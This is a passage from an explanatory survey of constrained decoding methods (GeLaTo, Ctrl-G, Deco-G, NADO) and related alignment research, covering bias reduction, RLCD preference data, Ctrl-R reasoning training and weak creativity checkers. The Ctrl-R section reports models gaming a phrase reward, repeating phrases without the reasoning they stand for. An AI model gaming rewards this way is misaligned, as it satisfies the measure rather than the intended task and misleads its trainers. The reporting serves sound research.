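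Unlike NADO, GeLaTo guarantees that the output meets the constraint. Its HMM calculation gives a success probability of exactly zero to any token that would make the constraint impossible to meet within the length limit, which excludes that token. The other success probabilities are only approximate, since they describe the HMM's continuations and not the base model's. A poor HMM can therefore make the writing awkward, but it can't cause a required word to be missing. Zhang and colleagues found that GeLaTo's BLEU score rose as its HMM came to match the base model better.

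On CommonGen, every sentence GeLaTo generated contained all the required words, and it scored 34.0 on BLEU-4, compared with 30.8 for NADO. Human judges rated the two closer together, giving GeLaTo 2.60 out of 3 overall and NADO 2.54.

GeLaTo handled only keywords, but Ctrl-G accepts any constraint that an automaton can encode. Standard algorithms can combine several automata into one, for example to require a set of phrases and a word limit. Ctrl-G also looks ahead, which can make its sentences more coherent than those produced by only banning tokens. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Guidance, a widely used library that only bans tokens, attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment about a suspect's silhouette.

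Zhang, Kung and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the combination with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at story editing. The models had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it while using given phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. An output counted as satisfactory if it met the constraints and human raters gave it more than 3 out of 5.

| Satisfactory outputs | Ctrl-G | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
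|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a passage | 92% | 56% | 43% |
| Filling a gap | 79% | 24% | 2% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, with an average quality of 4.40 against 4.08, but lost because it met the constraints only 57 percent of the time. The comparison also put GPT-4 at some disadvantage, because the experiment drew 128 outputs per request from each model and kept the most probable without checking whether it met the constraint. Using a simple rule to look for a valid output among GPT-4's 128 would probably have narrowed the gap a good deal. Both GPT models are now far behind the best models, so the result mainly shows that a small model with the right guidance could beat a much larger one at this task.

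### Leaving the format to a separate module

Constraints also matter outside creative writing, since software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) presents Deco-G, which puts only the task in the prompt and handles the format in a separate module built from a hidden Markov model and an automaton.

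Ctrl-G did not transfer well to this use. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only 61.6 percent of the problems in GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths questions. Its HMM was trained on text that Llama generated without a prompt, which differs greatly from Llama's answers to instructions. Deco-G's HMM was trained on more than a million answers to a thousand instructions. Deco-G also speeds up each step by using only the 200 most likely of the 4,096 hidden states.

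The table compares Deco-G with prompting the model to include the phrase "The final answer is". The fourth column is accuracy divided by the share of answers in the correct format, which estimates how often a correctly formatted answer was right.

| Model | Right format (prompt) | Accuracy (prompt) | Accuracy if format right (prompt) | Accuracy (Deco-G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 82.3% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
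| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 91.7% |

Deco-G was more accurate with all three models, and all its answers had the right format. Deng and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better reasoning, because the model no longer has to attend to the format. The fourth column supports this only for Qwen2.5. For the other two models, fixing badly formatted answers could account for the whole gain. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that badly formatted answers were always marked wrong, and the problems that led to them may have been harder than the rest.

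Deco-G's gains on other tasks were small. When Llama graded summaries, the average correlation between its scores and human scores was 0.418 with Deco-G, 0.411 with a prompt that asked for JSON, a common data format, and 0.372 with a prompt that asked for a plain sentence. The JSON prompt was stricter than the plain-sentence prompt but worked better, so a strict format does not always hurt performance.

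Two 2026 studies by other researchers help explain when it does. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output made every open-weight model it tested worse at reasoning and writing, while recent closed models were largely unaffected. Most of the harm came from the request in the prompt, and enforcing the format during decoding added little. Deng and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. When the prompt asked Llama for JSON, accuracy on GSM8k was 51.8 percent, and enforcing valid JSON during decoding raised it to 75.7 percent.

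*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that the harm from structured output depends on how close a task is to a model's limits. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89 percent of a set of hard maths problems whether it answered in JSON, in prose or with step-by-step reasoning, while the smaller Haiku's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points with structured output.

These findings support Deco-G's separation of task and format, at least for models of the size that Deng and colleagues tested. However, *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy without the HMM that Deco-G uses, either by letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass or by allowing extended thinking before the answer.

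### Costs and alternatives

All these methods except DiNADO-Merge add computation to every token. NADO takes at most twice as long as the base model. GeLaTo, at its best settings, took 128 seconds to generate a five-word CommonGen sentence, compared with 34 for GPT-2 alone. Deco-G has cut the time per token to 1.67 times normal, though larger automata slow it down. Each base model also needs its own HMM. The methods need the model's next-token probabilities, which companies selling access to a model often don't fully reveal.

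Insertion-based models start from the required words, so their output always includes all of them. *InsNet* (Lu, Meng and Peng, 2021) takes less computation to train than earlier insertion models, which had to process a training text again after every insertion. InsNet uses relative positions, so it processes each text only once. It can also insert several words at the same time, but this works better for translation than for stories, where the words depend heavily on one another.

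On CommonGen, InsNet's BLEU-4 score was only 18.7. It started from the words in the order and form given, but a natural sentence may need "drove" before "snow". It came much closer to NADO and GeLaTo on two datasets that fix the order and form of the keywords, scoring 5.8 on restaurant reviews and 5.0 on news, compared with 6.0 and 4.5 for NADO and 6.6 and 5.4 for GeLaTo.

The strongest rival to these methods is to state the constraint in the prompt. GPT-4 met 97.26 percent of the keyword constraints in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023). That is far above its score in the Ctrl-G comparison, so the task and the prompt matter a lot. Most other models in the study struggled when a word had to appear in a particular sentence. Peng and her co-authors reported in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) that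 success also depended on a keyword's position and that compound words caused trouble. Their remedy divides the task and merges the results, which requires more calls to the model and may make the text less coherent.

Current models are much stronger and probably include all the words on a short required list almost every time. At a success rate of 97 percent, checking each text and retrying after a failure would take 1.03 attempts on average, so steering would save almost nothing. Steering remains useful for small models, for long or unusual combinations of constraints, and when there is no time for a second attempt.

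A prompt can also change more than the constraint requires. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) compared texts from a model prompted to use the word "amazing" with texts from the same model properly conditioned on containing it. The prompted texts were much less varied and mostly used the word near the beginning, while its position in the conditioned texts was spread fairly evenly. For creative writing, where recent models' output is already repetitive, this loss of variety under prompting may be the best remaining argument for steering by success probability.

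Automata, however, only work for conditions that someone can state as an exact rule. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that no such rule exists for style or safety, because they depend on what the whole text means. It keeps the HMM but replaces the automaton with an estimate of how likely the rest of the text is to have the desired quality, so it loses the exact guarantee.

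## From constraints to intended behaviour

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers or users intend. A list of required words sets a very narrow goal, which a model meets fully by using them all. Peng's group has also worked on the much broader goals of fairness and harmlessness, partly with the same tools.

Peng mostly describes her work as control. The abstract of her talk at the University of Chicago uses "align" narrowly, to describe helping models "better align with user-specified constraints". In *David and Goliath*, her keynote at the SIGDial conference, Peng (2026) used the term "LLM steering". By then she was on sabbatical from UCLA and working at Google, according to SIGDial's *Keynote Speaker* page. Some papers she has co-authored address alignment directly. The broader idea that control over text leads to control over behaviour is an inference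 from those papers, and she doesn't argue for it in these statements.

### Fairness across many texts

Peng calls a model fair if features of its texts, such as sentiment, toxicity or regard, have similar distributions across texts that involve different groups of people. Bias is a discrepancy between those distributions. Regard means how a text affects the way society sees a person or group, and it can differ from sentiment. For example, a sentence about a kind man who died alone is sad but shows him in a good light.

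Measuring bias in this sense requires a classifier to label the texts. It also requires more than one feature, because a text can be unfair to women by insulting them, stereotyping them as weak, or discouraging them from using a system.

In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) reduced bias without changing the model's weights. Their method searches for a short string of tokens to place before the input, replacing tokens one at a time to make neutral and positive descriptions of two demographic groups more likely and negative ones less likely. The same search can increase bias if given a different objective, and Sheng and colleagues used this to find topics where the model treated groups unequally.

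They tested the method on DialoGPT, a dialogue model, with questions such as what a named person was known for. Adding the string raised the average regard from 0.30 to 0.53 for names popular among Black Americans and from 0.37 to 0.52 for names popular among White Americans. The gap between the two groups also shrank for names that the search had not used, from 0.08 to 0.02.

The original gap is less certain than the paper suggests. Sheng and colleagues split the names at random 100 times, and the resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. The real gap of 0.07 is a little over two standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely but plausible explanation. The paper's z-score of 22.7 seems to come from dividing by the standard error of the average over the 100 splits, which shrinks as the number of splits grows.

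Equal averages are also a weaker condition than similar distributions. If a model always describes one group neutrally, and another positively half the time and negatively half the time, both groups average zero. The paper's experiments with GPT-2 come closer to Peng's definition because they compare the shares of negative, neutral and positive texts. The gap in negative texts narrowed for all three pairs of groups, which differed by gender, race or sexual orientation. However, the added strings also changed the subject of the texts. The one for race led GPT-2 to write about nature and photography, so part of the improvement may have come from safer topics.

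Meng and colleagues suggest reducing social bias as a future use of NADO, their method for steering each token by its estimated chance of success. Their looser kind of control, which sets a target rate, could reduce a difference between groups. If $R$ is the share of the base model's texts that the checker accepts and $r$ is the target share, the controlled probability of a text is

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if the checker accepts } y\\[2mm] p(y)\,\dfrac{1-r}{1-R} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

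In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of a model's texts about group A and 75 percent of those about group B show neutral or positive regard, and the target is 80 percent for both. To reach it, the formula makes neutral or positive texts about A 1.33 times as likely and the rest half as likely. For B, the factors are 1.07 and 0.8. Meng and colleagues derived the formula but tested only strict constraints. The formula's success would also depend on the classifier. The classifier Sheng and colleagues used was 80 percent accurate on its test set, and if it made more errors on one group, equal measured rates would hide a real difference.

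### Preference data from opposed prompts

A string placed before the input has to be there every time, whereas preference training changes the model itself. It normally requires people to compare pairs of responses, which is slow and expensive. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, with Peng as a co-author, found a way to produce the pairs without human labels. RLCD stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, and it has four steps:

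1. **Write two prompts:** Take a conversation and make two versions of it that differ as little as possible. One asks for a harmless response, for example, and the other for a harmful one.
2. **Generate a pair:** Have the untrained model answer both versions, and label the answer to the positive prompt as better without checking it.
3. **Train a preference model:** Train a copy of the model to give the better response $o_+$ a higher score than the worse one $o_-$.
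4. **Train the language model:** Use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the usual form of step 3, the preference model computes a score $s$ for each response, and training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(o_+)-s(o_-))}}$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that $o_+$ is better. With a score difference of 1 it is about 0.73, and with no difference it is 0.5.

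Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with two existing methods. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) generates two responses from the same prompt and uses a model to label the better one. The two responses are often so similar that the label is close to random. Context distillation fine-tunes the model only on responses to the positive prompt, so the model has no bad examples to learn from.

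All the methods trained LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, but the preference data came from either that model or one with 30 billion. The table compares RLCD with RLAIF. People judged 200 pairs per comparison on an eight-point scale, where 4.5 is a tie. GPT-4 judged 1,000 pairs, and its columns show how often it preferred RLCD.

| Task | People, 7B data | People, 30B data | GPT-4, 7B data | GPT-4, 30B data |
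|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 4.71 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 4.51 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 4.76 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

In human ratings, RLCD's large advantage over RLAIF at 7B nearly vanished at 30B, where GPT-4 preferred RLAIF for outlines. This is probably because the larger model was better at telling two similar responses apart. When Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the model relabel them, GPT-4 strongly preferred the version with the original labels at 7B, but preferred the relabelled version for outlines at 30B. RLCD kept a clear lead over context distillation in helpfulness and outlines at both sizes. Today's models are much better judges than LLaMA-30B, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

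Checking the preference models against 2,000 human judgments gave more troubling results. On harmlessness, RLCD's preference model agreed with people 52.4 percent of the time with the 7B data and 55.9 percent with the 30B data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. RLAIF's did worse than guessing, at 35.6 and 45.7 percent. People still found the model trained with RLCD less harmful than the original LLaMA. A weak training signal can apparently improve behaviour on average, but it gives little assurance about any single response. Yang and colleagues note that the human labels may contain errors.

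*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) addresses the weakness in step 2, that a positive prompt does not guarantee a better response. Its method, DLMA, keeps the opposed prompts but also has the model use them to score its own responses. It replaces the reinforcement-learning stage with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

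### Steering what a model tries during training

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model almost never solves a problem by working backwards, training has almost no chance to reinforce the habit. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Ctrl-R, which uses Ctrl-G's word-by-word guidance during training. Peng is one of the paper's ten authors.

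Ctrl-R represents each reasoning pattern by a few phrases. For working backwards, a solution must contain "working backwards" or "thinking in reverse", and for induction it must contain a phrase such as "look for a pattern". For each attempt at a problem, the system picks one pattern and steers the model toward that pattern's phrases. Once a phrase appears, the guidance stops and the model finishes the solution by itself. The reward depends only on the answer, so repeating the phrase earns no extra reward.

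The guided attempts are not what the model would have written alone, and Ctrl-R corrects for this with an importance weight. If $p$ is the model's own distribution and $q$ the guided one, the weight of a solution $y$ is

$$w(y) = \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

A solution that guidance made 100 times as likely has a weight $w$ of 0.01. Training multiplies the solution's influence by $w^\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The solution counts fully with $\beta = 0$, for about 0.4 with $\beta = 0.2$, and for 0.01 with $\beta = 1$. If the guidance rules out every solution without the phrase, as Ctrl-G is designed to do, even the full correction cannot restore those solutions, because the model never wrote them.

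Kung and colleagues further trained two language models with and without Ctrl-R and averaged their scores on six maths benchmarks. They also trained a model that handles images and tested it on six other benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary training | Bonus reward for the phrases | Ctrl-R ($\beta = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.58 | 32.88 | 33.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.89 | 55.28 | 56.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (images) | 44.57 | 46.01 | 47.17 |

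The gains are consistent but small. Nearly half of the 8B model's gain comes from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. Kung and colleagues also used each method's best result across training checkpoints, which makes differences of a point or so harder to trust.

The amount of correction mattered. The 1.7B model scored 31.79 with no correction and 32.46 with full correction, both slightly below ordinary training. Without correction, the model learned from solutions in which guidance had forced the phrase into nonsense. In one of them, the model gave its answer, then produced gibberish and a heading that began "Going back to the soldiers whose chests". This satisfied the constraint for backtracking, but the model had not gone back over anything. With full correction, the model learned almost entirely from solutions it would have written anyway.

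After training with Ctrl-R, the 8B model worked backwards, backtracked and used induction more often on one benchmark, even without guidance. Its answers that contained these patterns were also right more often. The bonus reward mostly taught the model to comment that it was overthinking, with little benefit to its accuracy. A phrase can help a model discover a useful way of reasoning, but rewarding the phrase directly may only teach the model to repeat it.

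### Learning the form of an answer

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, had found a similar problem in instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each with a written description, so that it can do new tasks from their descriptions. They used a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, with 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. For some models, they reduced the descriptions of classification tasks to the list of allowed answers and removed the descriptions of other tasks entirely. These models did almost as well as models trained on the full descriptions. Training with wrong worked examples also made almost no difference when there were 50 or fewer training items per task.

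After training on one item per task, the model gave an allowed label in 97 percent of its classification answers, up from 27 percent, and its accuracy rose from 12.8 to 43 percent. Picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6 percent, so the model had apparently learned little more than what an answer should look like. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, so more data did teach it something beyond the format.

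Constraining decoding helped to separate a model's ability to do the task from its ability to follow the output format. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0 percent, worse than guessing, because many of its answers were not among the allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to those labels, T0 scored 51.3 percent and their own model scored 47.1 percent, reversing the original ranking.

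The study did not cover models trained on human preferences or models above 7 billion parameters, and it does not describe current chatbots. Its own follow-up found a different result for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wider range of instructions. Without the full description, Alpaca's overlap with reference answers on generation tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Knowing the format alone also can't explain GPT-4's high success rate with required keywords. The study's lesson about testing still applies, because a higher score on an instruction benchmark does not show that a model follows instructions unless the model also beats a baseline that ignores them.

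### Weak checkers

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that NADO needs a good checker and that some checkers may capture only a "superficial shortcut". Their formality classifier may have given lower scores to sentences with "uh", "hmm" or "gonna", and NADO tended to fix those words.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), with Peng as senior author, found in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that creativity is much harder to check than formality. They tested four automatic measures in three domains. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. The Creativity Index measures how much of the wording does not appear on the web. The template measure detects common grammatical patterns, and the fourth measure uses a language model as a judge. Each pair in the table gives the result for the more creative texts first. Higher values should mean more creativity, except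 for templates.

| Domain | Perplexity | Creativity Index | Texts with a common template | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story plots | 7.03 / 7.36 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 77.3% / 96.7% | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Problem-solving | 13.98 / 14.11 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 38.7% / 31.9% | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Research papers | 8.62 / 8.50 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 54.6% / 63.2% | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No measure clearly separated the two groups in all three domains. The judge looked best on averages but was poor at individual decisions. When Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, just 3 of the 150 creative plots qualified. Asking whether a solution was unconventional, instead of whether it was conventional, produced contradictory verdicts in about 20 percent of cases.

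The labels may also be unreliable. Lu and colleagues counted every human-written plot as creative and every model-written one as uncreative, and they counted a paper as creative if a conference had accepted it. Annotators who checked 30 pairs per domain agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in the labels.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate 100 human and 100 AI stories directly. The Creativity Index had almost no correlation with their creativity ratings (0.07). People rated the human stories (3.16) and AI stories (3.27) about equally creative, while a model judge gave every AI story a perfect 5. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the judge had favoured the human plots. The judges, prompts and texts all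 differed, but a measure that can favour human writing in one study and AI writing in another is a poor target for training. When every AI story gets full marks, the scores also don't show which ones to improve.

Explicit constraints avoid many of these problems because people can read and test them, and Ctrl-G can guarantee that the output meets them regardless of what the model has learned. Even when a constraint is a poor stand-in for the real aim, as the phrases in Ctrl-R are, its failures are easier to find than those of a preference model, whose scores come without an explanation. Kung and colleagues could calculate how strongly guidance had affected each solution, look at the worst cases and reduce their influence.

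This could matter for AI agents that act on a computer, although none of these papers tests it. An automaton could limit an agent to a list of approved commands, even if the agent's training had gone wrong. But it could not check whether the user wanted an approved command to delete a particular file. Someone still has to decide which conditions are worth checking, and the easiest to check may not matter most. Peng raises this concern about measures of bias, quoting other researchers' warning about measuring "only what is convenient to measure". Her answer is to keep people involved and to keep revising what the measures cover.
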